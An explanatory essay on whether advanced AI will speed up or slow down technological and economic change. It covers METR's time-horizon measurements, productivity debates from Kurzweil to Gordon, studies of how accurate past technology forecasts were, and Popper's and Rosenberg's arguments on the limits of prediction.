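# Will advanced AI make the future faster or slower? The pace of technological change and the limits of predicting it

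## What does it mean for the future to come faster or slower?

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing software or reading a medical scan. These systems have improved quickly over the past several years, and people who study them disagree about how this will affect the overall pace of technological change. Some expect a century's worth of invention within a decade. Others expect AI to take decades to change the economy, as electricity and the computer did. A smaller group thinks AI could slow progress.

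Part of the disagreement comes from the word "faster", which could refer to at least three things. The first is AI capability, or how hard a task the best AI systems can do. The second is science and technology in general, or how quickly people, with or without AI, make discoveries and turn them into working devices and medicines. The third is economic and social change, or how quickly incomes, jobs, laws and habits change. AI capability contributes to science, and science to the economy, but the delays can be long.

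METR's ratings of AI systems are a small example of how far the speeds can diverge. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates each one by its time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record of these ratings, listed OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. Nine months later, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

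Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. AI quickly identified its biological target and designed its molecule. DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç*, a Turkish news report, puts the early discovery stage at 18 months. According to *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), from the drug's developer, Insilico Medicine, the final trial will enrol 320 patients and run for 52 weeks of treatment. The first patient took a dose in September 2026. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval three to four years after the start of this phase, under favourable conditions (Insilico Medicine, 2026). That is only a little quicker than normal. According to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, successful drugs in 2011–2020 spent about 3.3 years in the final trial phase and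 1.3 years with the regulator, out of roughly 10.5 years from first human trial to approval. A better AI model would not shorten the 52 weeks of treatment. Even after approval, the drug will reach patients only once hospitals stock it and doctors prescribe it.

When speeds diverge like this, whatever doesn't speed up becomes slow by comparison. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates this with a thought experiment. If every process in history ran ten times faster, the same events would happen in the same order, just closer together. But if only technology sped up tenfold, people would not think ten times faster, and many institutions would keep their fixed schedules. This would resemble a world where technology moves at its old pace but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

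"Faster" is also easy to confuse with "sooner". A technology can arrive years earlier than forecasters expected even if the pace of progress hasn't changed, because their forecast was wrong.

### Growth curves

A quantity grows linearly when each year adds the same amount, and exponentially when each year multiplies it by the same factor. An exponentially growing quantity has a constant doubling time, which is the time it takes to double. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, growth is faster than exponential. An S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Here are all four, starting from 1:

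| Year | Linear (adds 1 a year) | Exponential (doubles every year) | Faster than exponential (×2, then ×3, then ×4...) | S-curve (ceiling of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 14 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 5,040 | 39 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 362,880 | 72 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 39,916,800 | 91 |

(The S-curve follows the standard logistic formula, here 100 / (1 + 99 × 2⁻ᵗ) after t years, rounded. Its growth rate falls in proportion to the room left below the ceiling.)

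In the exponential column, the yearly gain rises from 1 in the first year to 512 in the tenth. Most people would call that speeding up, but the rate of progress stays at one doubling per year. Someone who learned the doubling time in year 1 could have calculated the figure for year 10 in advance. In the faster-than-exponential column, the same person would have expected about a thousand and gotten 40 million. This is why it makes sense to reserve the word "acceleration" for a rise in the rate itself. A steady exponential can be extremely fast and still be predictable to anyone who knows the rate, while a shrinking doubling time means that something about the process has changed.

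The S-curve is hard to distinguish from the exponential early on. The two match after two years, and after three the S-curve is behind by only 1, a gap that any noise in the measurements would hide. This is partly why METR does not fit an S-curve to its time horizons. With data from only the early part of the curve, tiny differences in the measurements lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

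### Measuring AI and stating forecasts

Most measurements of AI capability come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems. Once the best systems score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated, and researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores cannot be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out that this leaves no continuous series of scores from which to draw a long trend line. A person looking at speech recognition scores in 2013 might have guessed the scores for 2015, but could not have foreseen the jump in reading comprehension after 2016.

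METR introduced the time horizon in 2025 to get around this. The group pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The same scale can therefore measure very weak and very strong systems. Second Thoughts gives a time horizon of about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025.

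The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the system works alone, since AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. A system with a two-hour horizon also cannot do everything a person can do in two hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of task. METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves operating a computer by looking at the screen.

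Training compute, the total amount of calculation developers use to train a model, is an input to AI systems, not an output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training compute for notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010. At that rate, it doubles every five and a half months and grows by a factor of more than three million per decade. By the definition above, even this growth is not acceleration as long as the yearly factor stays constant.

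Forecasts of these quantities often use two statistical terms, the median and the confidence interval. The median forecast of a group is the middle one when the forecasts are put in order. If five people expect some event in 2028, 2030, 2033, 2040 and 2090, the median is 2033, while the average is 2044 because of the one very late forecast. For a single forecaster, the median is the date by which they think the event has an even chance of having happened. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for chance in the data. Statisticians build a 95% interval by a method whose ranges contain the true value 95 times out of 100. Forecasters also use the term more loosely, for a range of dates to which they attach a stated probability. METR puts its usual error bars at a factor of about two in each direction, so an estimate of two hours could mean anything from one hour to four,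 and the bars are wider still for the strongest models.

### Two older pictures of technology

The argument over whether technology is speeding up is older than today's AI. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that progress accelerates because each generation of tools helps people build the next, and because success attracts more money and effort. When one method reaches its limits, he argued, another takes over. His main evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The computing speed that $1,000 could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. This growth was faster than exponential and continued across five kinds of hardware, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

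Kurzweil generalised from computers to all technology. He claimed that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century should bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. (This counts 20 years' worth in the first decade, 40 in the second, and so on up to 10,240 in the tenth.) By the same count, the years from 2001 to 2026 should bring a full century of progress. The claim is hard to check because there is no agreed unit of technological progress. For the longer run, Kurzweil relied on a chart of milestones in the history of life and technology, which come closer and closer together. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical book chapter on Kurzweil, objects that the chart shows only a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale. The objection has force because people remember recent events in finer detail than ancient ones, so a list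 drawn up in almost any century would probably seem to speed up towards its own date.

The stagnation thesis is that progress slowed over much the same decades. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, based it on US labour productivity, or output per hour of work. Gordon (2012), *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, reports that productivity grew 2.3% a year from 1891 to 1972, 1.4% from 1972 to 1996, 2.5% from 1996 to 2004 and 1.3% from 2004 to 2012. Output per hour doubles in 30 years at the first rate and in 53 at the last. Gordon argues that the great inventions of the late nineteenth century, above all electricity, the combustion engine and running water, brought gains that could happen only once. Travel, for example, went from the speed of a horse to that of the Boeing 707 in 1958 and has not become faster since. Computers raised productivity growth for only eight years. Gordon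 liked to ask audiences whether they would give up everything invented since 2002 or their running water and indoor toilets, and they found the answer so obvious that they laughed.

The economist Tyler Cowen reached a similar view from family life and family incomes. *Innovation Is Doing Little for Incomes* (Cowen, 2011) compared the changes that a grandmother born in 1905 had seen, such as electricity, cars and antibiotics, with the more modest ones since 1962. The income evidence is more open to dispute. Lane Kenworthy's figures, reproduced in Asymptosis' *It’s Not the Innovation, It’s the Distribution. Lane Kenworthy on Tyler Cowen*, show that median American family income grew 2.7% a year in 1947–73 and only 0.7% in 1973–2007. But economic output per family slowed much less, from 2.6% to 1.7%. So a good part of the slowdown in family incomes reflects who received the gains, and only the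 rest can reflect a slowdown in innovation.

Computing can advance quickly while productivity grows slowly. Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer now gives its owner 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Kurzweil's best data describe the speed of one technology and Gordon's describe the speed of an economy, so both can be right. They conflict only where Kurzweil extends the computer trend to technology as a whole. Newer productivity figures have not settled the matter. US output per hour grew at an annualised 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), and CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that such gains can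 also come from firms cutting surplus hours after a downturn.

### What people expect of AI

The expectation that AI will speed up technological progress rests on a calculation about research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of research AI systems could do grows about 25-fold, because efficiency improves tenfold and hardware grows 2.5-fold. AI's growth adds little to total research effort while its share is tiny. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, total effort starts to grow at close to the AI rate, and the paper predicts a century of technological progress in less than ten years. This prediction depends on the trends lasting until that point. The paper also predicts that mathematics and computer science will speed up most and drug development less, and that human decision-making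 will struggle to keep up.

Those who expect AI to spread at the pace of past technologies start from the economic record. US income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, through electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. In a lecture of May 2026, Jones set out a "business as usual" scenario in which AI is the latest invention to keep that rate going, though he also thinks growth could accelerate gradually. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, takes much longer than invention. Electric motors date from the late 1800s and took about fifty years to transform factories, according to *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*. Cowen now belongs roughly in this camp. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, from February 2025, he guessed that AI would add half a percentage point to annual economic growth. Added to 2% growth, that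 would shorten the time incomes take to double from 35 years to 28.

Fewer people argue that AI slows things down, and their claim has a mild and a strong form. The mild form, which appears in Social Europe, is that AI will raise productivity less than computers did, because it creates a bottleneck (a step that limits the speed of the whole process) that earlier digital tools mostly avoided. This still predicts small gains. The strong form is that science or the economy would end up moving more slowly than it would have without AI. That is much harder to show, because nobody can observe the world without AI.

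## How accurate have past technology forecasts been?

These expectations about AI are technology forecasts, and researchers have checked how accurate older ones were. The hit rates they report for long-range forecasts range from 14% to 76%. Much of that gap comes from differences in what they counted as a hit.

### What counts as a hit

In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002) compared the list with what had happened. According to a review by Muehlhauser (2017) for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, eight judges with backgrounds in industry and academic science independently rated each forecast on a scale from 1 ("Bingo", a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What?",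 as in "What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower.

About 45% of the forecasts passed. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many applications of lasers. They gave their worst ratings to human hibernation (listed twice, for short and long periods), nuclear explosives for excavation and mining, and inexpensive missile defence.

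Success depended heavily on the field. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those on computers and communication were right, against less than about 50% in every other field. His explanation is that computing and communication were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so Kahn and Wiener had a trend to follow. The economist Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, made a related point about pace. Someone who in 1966 had projected the historic rate of progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the only large area in which that person would have expected too little. (This fits Gordon's view that most technology outside computing slowed down.)

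Measured accuracy also depends on how strict the judge is. Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, later judged the same 100 forecasts alone and found that 49% had clearly come true by 2000. He thought another 25% were close, so a more lenient judge could have reported 74%.

The 14% figure comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). The study used 310 checkable forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). A forecast counted as a success if its date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared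 with 14% of longer-range forecasts.

The 76% figure comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists then scored the predictions they felt competent to judge. A prediction counted as entirely true if, by 2020, someone anywhere in the world had built the system and proved it in tests, was selling it, or was using it even experimentally. The scientists could also give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. Predictions about information technologies again did better, averaging 0.87 for sensing, cyber warfare and command systems, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles.

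These two results conflict much less than they seem to, because Kott and Perconti checked whether a technology existed by the forecast date, while Fye and colleagues checked whether it arrived close to that date. If someone predicted in 1996 that a system would arrive in 2020, and engineers had it ready in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a full success. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because 2005 falls outside their window of about 2013 to 2027.

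### The effect of method and horizon

Fye and colleagues looked at nine attributes of each forecast, including its technology area, country of origin and type of publication. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. A 2012 follow-up raised the number of checked forecasts to 1,055 and found the same two effects, according to New Space Economy.

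Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether this also held for forecasts of ten years or more on subjects other than technology, so it commissioned a further study. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. They covered population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources as well as technology. Analysts could establish what had happened for 435 of them. Under the same 30% rule, 152 were hits, or 35%. The rate was 37% for technology and only 18% for the economy. By method, leaving out two that had fewer than ten forecasts each, the results were:

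| Method | Forecasts checked | Hits | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 38 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 15 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 41 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 40 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 10 | 16% |

The effect of the method is hard to separate from that of the source document, so the table is weaker support for trends over experts than it appears. Essentially all the expert forecasts come from one 1964 report by the research institute RAND, and all the qualitative trends come from one NASA report. Another NASA document supplied 28 quantitative trend forecasts, and 19 of them succeeded, which is half of the 38 successes for that method. Without that document, the success rate for quantitative trends falls to 37%, about the same as for models. The differences between methods may therefore arise partly because NASA forecast well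 and RAND's panel forecast badly.

The three methods at the top of the table had success rates well above the rate for an uninformed guess, which is about 21%. Mullins concludes that every method beat guessing, but the data don't support this for expert opinion, which was right 10 times out of 58 (17%) after Mullins removed outliers. The statistical test could show only that a method was worse than guessing, and a failure to show that isn't evidence that the method is better.

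A newer study found a similar success rate for experts' forecasts. Since the 1970s, Japan has run large Delphi surveys about science and technology, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see feedback on the group's answers in between. HSE University's *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation* reports that researchers at the Russian university checked 647 observations on 167 transport topics from these surveys and found that about 25% of the predictions had come true. Predictions from the second round, in which experts are supposed to improve on their first answers, were slightly less accurate than those from the first (23.4% against 26.4%).

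On time horizon, the two studies that use the 30% rule seem to disagree. Fye and colleagues found a steep fall in accuracy beyond ten years, while Mullins found no significant difference between forecasts of 10 years, 11–20 years and more than 20. Part of the reason is that the rule gets more generous with distance. A ten-year forecast has to land in a seven-year window, but a thirty-year forecast has a window of 19 years. Mullins calculated how often a guess would succeed by assuming that the event was equally likely in any of 59 years. The chance for a ten-year forecast is then 7/59, or 12%, and for a thirty-year forecast it is 19/59, or 32%. Setting these chances beside the actual results changes the picture:

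| Horizon | Actual success rate | Success rate of a guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 33% | 13–22% |
| More than 20 years | 36% | 23–38% |

Ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as guesses, but forecasts for more than twenty years did little or no better than guesses. The 59-year assumption is crude, and Open Philanthropy does not find this kind of baseline convincing. With any baseline, though, the window widens as the horizon lengthens, so an equal success rate at a longer horizon means less skill. On this reading, Mullins's data are compatible with the earlier finding that longer-range forecasts are less accurate.

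Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to put an event too late as too early, and Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts. This contradicts the common belief that futurists always promise too much too soon. However, Mullins could calculate an error in years only for the 236 events, out of 423, that had happened. This leaves out events that were forecast too early and still haven't happened, so the full record probably leans towards optimism. The direction of error can also differ between technologies. Forecasters in a recent tournament expected too little of AI and too much of climate technology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

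### Getting the timing wrong and getting the direction wrong

A forecaster can be wrong about when a technology will arrive, or about which technologies will matter and what people will use them for. Most of these studies measure only the timing of things somebody predicted. Kott and Perconti note that they did not count technologies that appeared without anyone forecasting them, and they consider such a miss as serious as a false prediction.

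Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, checked the 40 breakthrough technologies that *MIT Technology Review* named in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005, ten each year. The magazine had promised that they would soon have a profound impact on the economy and daily life. Around 2015, four of them had markets above $10 billion (data mining, power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage), fourteen had markets below $100 million, and seven were too vague to measure. Eight technologies that the magazine never picked had also passed $10 billion, including cloud computing at $175 billion and smartphones at $400 billion, although the 2005 list did have a loosely related entry on cell-phone viruses.

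The test is harsh in some ways. Funk chose the eight missed technologies in hindsight, and a 2015 deadline penalises anything that develops slowly. Natural language processing, a 2001 pick, had a market of only $1–5 billion in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. But it's hard to blame the test for the editors' failure to pick the smartphone. They consulted leading experts, who knew what was happening in university laboratories, but the smartphone came from companies combining parts that mostly existed already.

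Forecasts of timing and forecasts of direction fail in different ways because they depend on different information. To estimate when something will reach a given price or performance, a forecaster can measure how fast it has been improving. That requires a series of past measurements, which nobody had for smartphone sales in 2001. Extrapolating a trend can give a date that is too early or too late, but it can't predict a product that does not yet exist. Direction depends on what people turn out to want and which of several rival products wins. Kay notes that automated grocery stores, which Kahn and Wiener expected, were technically feasible by 1998, but people didn't want them.

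The Japanese surveys support the same conclusion. Their forecasts were least accurate for technologies in the middle of their development, when companies were first putting them to use, and more accurate for both younger and more mature ones. One of the researchers suggests this is because several similar solutions compete commercially at that stage. For example, experts found it hard to foresee that battery cars would beat hydrogen ones (HSE University).

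Mullins's data don't support the popular claim that experts are good at predicting whether something will happen and trends are good for predicting when. Only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts in those data came true at any date, compared with 52 of the 78 based on quantitative trends. The claim comes from earlier work by Fye and colleagues, who found that expert methods produced the largest number of forecasts whose events eventually took place. It may still hold elsewhere, since nearly all the experts in Mullins's data sat on one panel, but it is weaker than its popularity suggests.

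The effects of a technology are even harder to predict. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with the outcomes. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. Technical expertise helped little, and expertise in the specific subject did not help at all. Mullins's 18% for economic forecasts is consistent with these results, although more than half of those forecasts used scenarios, a relatively weak method in every case. Of the three speeds, forecasters have therefore had the most trouble with economic and social change.

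### How far the scores can be trusted

Open Philanthropy reviewed past forecasts to find out how far to rely on long-range ones, and its main conclusion was that the record is very hard to learn from. Many of the forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which this came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another from the same year said that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. Mullins observes that the bazooka dates from 1942, so the forecasters presumably meant something else. In Mullins's sample, 41% of the forecasts needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation. Any single hit rate is therefore rough, as the two gradings of Kahn and Wiener's list also show.

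Selection is a bigger problem, because researchers can score only specific forecasts whose outcomes were recorded. Mullins had to leave out more than 40% of the usable ones. Forecasts also differ in difficulty. A forecaster can build up a good record with easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion, and without a simple baseline from the time, nobody can tell how hard the old forecasts were. These differences matter most when comparing methods. Forecasters use trend lines where steady data exist, as with city populations, and ask experts about things like intelligent machines, for which there is little data to plot. Trend lines may therefore have been more accurate because they were used for easier questions.

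The evidence that forecasts about computing have been more accurate than others is stronger, because this comparison is meant to measure how difficult different subjects are to forecast. Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found that computing forecasts did better, using different lists of forecasts and different scoring rules. None of them could say for certain why.

Hit rates also ignore how confident forecasters were. If half of 100 events happen, a forecaster who gave each a 50% chance was well calibrated and one who gave each a 90% chance was overconfident, but both get the same hit rate. Few of the old forecasters stated their confidence in numbers, and the researchers who scored them often removed what hedging there was. Kott and Perconti turned statements that something might be available into statements that it would be. Mullins treated any probability of at least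 60% as a prediction that the event would happen, so a well-calibrated forecaster who gave every event a 60% chance would be marked wrong about 40% of the time.

Kahn and Wiener gave some indication of how confident they were in their forecasts. They wrote that they would probably agree with about 90–95% of the estimates on their list, and Muehlhauser concluded that they probably did not mean something weaker. Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they would have accepted odds between one to five and five to one, or probabilities of 17% to 83%. They must therefore have put the main hundred above 83%. Only about 45% of those forecasts were right, so they were greatly overconfident. For most of the other forecasters, no such check is possible, and hit rates alone cannot show whether they knew how uncertain they were.

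### Nuclear power and solar modules

The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and two years later solar cells powered the satellite Vanguard I. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compare how the costs of the two technologies changed. For several decades, US forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three. The actual cost varied a lot but generally rose, by a factor of two or three.

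Solar modules cost $256 per watt of capacity in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 they cost $0.82 per watt, about 2,330 times less. The price fell by an average of about 12.7% a year, halving roughly every five years. The rest of a solar installation has not become cheaper as quickly.

Someone who predicted in 1956 that the price of solar power would fall by a steady 10% a year would have expected a price of about $4.70 in 2013, nearly six times the actual figure. As a ratio, this error is larger than the nuclear forecasters' error. The solar forecast would still have been more useful, because a government or an investor could have learned from it that solar power was going to become hundreds of times cheaper. A small error in a yearly rate grows very large over half a century, which is one reason exact long-range figures fail even when the forecaster has understood what is going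 on.

The nuclear error is more worrying because it lasted so long. One forecast that is too low by a factor of three could be bad luck, but forecasters who make the same mistake for decades are not learning from their results. Farmer and Lafond mention herding, shared information and vested interests as common sources of bias in expert opinion. So even if errors balance out across hundreds of forecasts, as Fye and colleagues found, forecasts for one technology can be wrong in the same direction for a generation.

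## Is technological change unpredictable in principle?

Forecasters could avoid some of these errors by checking their own records and ignoring fashion in their field. But several thinkers have argued that no forecaster, however careful, can predict some parts of technological change. If they are right, better methods can improve forecasts only up to a point.

### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

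The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By "historicism" Popper meant theories that claim to have found laws of historical development and to predict the next stages of history from them. (In a review of the book, *Historical Laws*, Herbert Marcuse complained that he often couldn't work out which theory Popper was attacking.) *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post, gives the argument as Popper set it out in the preface. It has five steps:

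1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of historical development on which to base predictions.
5. So historicists are pursuing an aim they cannot reach.

The first step is hard to dispute, since nobody could have predicted the course of the twentieth century without knowing about antibiotics and nuclear weapons. The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Popper found convincing in itself: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". According to the blog post, if someone in 1957 had clearly understood how the internet would work, it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957 and not a future discovery.

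The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre makes the same point with an example he credits to Popper. Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first person describes a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, then stops, aghast. The first person has just invented the wheel by describing it, so nobody will invent it in the future.

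MacIntyre limits the claim to radically new ideas. A flying machine doesn't count as one, because anyone who knows about birds and machines can put the two together, as Jules Verne did. A lucky guess wouldn't refute the claim, which is only that nobody can have good grounds for predicting a radically new idea before having it.

With these limits the argument is sound, but it applies less widely than the example suggests, because the wheel is an unusual case. A description of a wheel is close to a design for one, yet even that would not have been enough to build it. Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel* dates the invention to about 3500 BC, when people were already casting metal alloys and making harps. David Anthony, an anthropologist, told the magazine that the stroke of brilliance was the concept of the wheel and axle, but that making one was also difficult. So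 a Stone Age person who had the idea could still have asked when somebody would build a working cart.

For many technologies the gap between description and design is much wider, because people can say what a device would do without knowing how to build it. Kahn and Wiener put human hibernation on their list of forecasts in 1967 without inventing it, and although the forecast was wrong, it was coherent.

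Popper accepted that his short argument for the second step was not a logical proof. He gave what he considered a proof in separate work, which was not published until 1982. He concluded that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. This is plausible in a simple case, since a computer cannot announce the result of a calculation before finishing it.

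This limit applies to a predictor's own results. A visitor from a country with wheels could have predicted quite well what neighbours without them would soon build, at least if the visitor kept the forecast private, since a forecast can change what people do. But humanity as a whole has no better-informed neighbour, so the limit holds at the frontier of knowledge.

MacIntyre also makes a weaker argument from mathematics. He imagines a computer program that uses the present state of the subject and the talents of living mathematicians to name some unproved statements that somebody will prove within ten years. He argues that such a program would need a mechanical procedure for telling which statements are provable. The logician Alonzo Church showed that no such procedure exists for any system rich enough to express arithmetic. MacIntyre concludes that the future of mathematics is unpredictable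 as a matter of logic.

Church's result only rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every statement. A program doesn't need such a procedure to be usually right about a few statements it names, and a mathematician doesn't need one to give a famous conjecture a 70% chance of being settled within a decade.

The mathematician's bet illustrates the main reply to Popper, which is that people can estimate how often discoveries will come, what things will cost, or when a machine will reach a given level of performance without knowing the content of the discoveries involved. An insurance company can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Someone who in 1956 expected the price of solar modules to fall by 10% a year didn't need to know anything about the modules of 2013. A forecaster in 1950 could have extended Kurzweil's curve of computing speed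 without being able to describe an integrated circuit. Whether such projections usually work is an empirical question, and for many technologies the evidence is encouraging.

In the same preface, Popper wrote that his argument refutes the prediction of history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences it. The argument allows other kinds of social prediction. Economists, for example, can still test a theory by predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions.

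How much future discoveries limit prediction depends on how far ahead one looks. Most of the technology that people will use in five years already exists, at least as a prototype, so discoveries not yet made have little time to matter. Over a century, they could matter more than everything else. If AI speeds up discovery, as many people expect, today's knowledge will be a good guide for a shorter period.

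### Why inventors misjudge their own inventions

Forecasting can still be hard after somebody has made the discovery. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the economist Nathan Rosenberg looked at successful inventions and argued that people failed to foresee their effects even after engineers had shown that they worked.

One of Rosenberg's cases is the laser. The patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first refused to apply for a patent on it. According to Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his research on the laser, they explained that light waves had never been important to communications, so the invention had little bearing on the company's interests. To see their mistake, they would have had to know about another invention, optical fibre. A laser is of little use for telephone calls without fibre to carry the light, and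 the fibre of the early 1960s was too primitive. Rosenberg mentions an excellent book on the telecommunications industry, published as late as 1981, that does not discuss fibre optics.

The best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once. The first fibre-optic cable, in 1988, could carry 40,000, and the cables of the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million. Rosenberg argues that the effect of one invention often depends on another, complementary invention that may not exist yet. Popper's problem applies here too, because the lawyers could not have foreseen what the laser would do for telephones without foreseeing later discoveries about glass.

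The history of steam power shows two further difficulties. British inventors built the steam engine in the eighteenth century to pump water out of flooded mines, and for a long time people regarded it only as a pump. After a series of improvements it drove textile factories and iron mills, then railways and steamships, and later in the nineteenth century it generated electricity. These uses had little to do with draining mines. Rosenberg thinks inventors often work on a narrow problem and find a solution that turns out to be useful in industries they know nothing about.

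At sea, steam also had to compete with an older technology that was still improving. Some of the greatest improvements in wooden sailing ships came between 1850 and 1880, just after the arrival of iron-hulled steamships and more efficient engines. Shipbuilders redesigned hulls to carry more cargo at higher speed, and labour-saving machinery cut crews by two-thirds. Steamships did not displace sailing ships until the beginning of the twentieth century. A forecaster who compared the new steamships with the sailing ships of 1850 would have predicted the change too early. Rosenberg suspects competition from steam caused the improvements in sail, although he admits the timing may have been a coincidence.

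For cases like the laser, Rosenberg prefers the word "ignorance" to "uncertainty". A gambler with two dice is uncertain about the next throw but knows every possible result and its odds. The lawyers at Bell Labs could not have listed the laser's possible uses, let alone put a probability on each.

Rosenberg calls his evidence anecdotal, though his cases include many of the most important inventions of the twentieth century. Luc Soete, an economist who commented on Rosenberg's paper, suspected that the selection was biased. Historians take an interest in technologies because their effects were surprising, so a collection of famous cases will make surprise look more common than it is. Soete asked for a list of major inventions chosen by a rule that ignores surprise, so that the surprising ones could be counted. Without such a list, Rosenberg's cases show that inventors can be badly wrong about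 how their inventions will be used, but not how often they are.

Soete also doubted that all research is equally uncertain. He argued that the search for new drugs involves a lot of trial and error, while chip designers follow a fairly straightforward path towards smaller components. This agrees with the finding that forecasts about computing have been more accurate than others. But his point about chips applies to their performance, and a forecaster who predicts this correctly can still be wrong about how people will use the chips.

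Rosenberg's account of the early computer shows how the two kinds of mistake are connected. Around 1949, Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market for computers. Rosenberg partly defends this often-mocked judgment, because the first electronic digital computer had 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a room more than 100 feet long, and the market for machines like that may well have been tiny. Watson failed to anticipate how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become. With a good forecast of the rate of improvement, he still would not have known that department stores would do their billing by computer, but he would have known that the market would be much larger than it looked.

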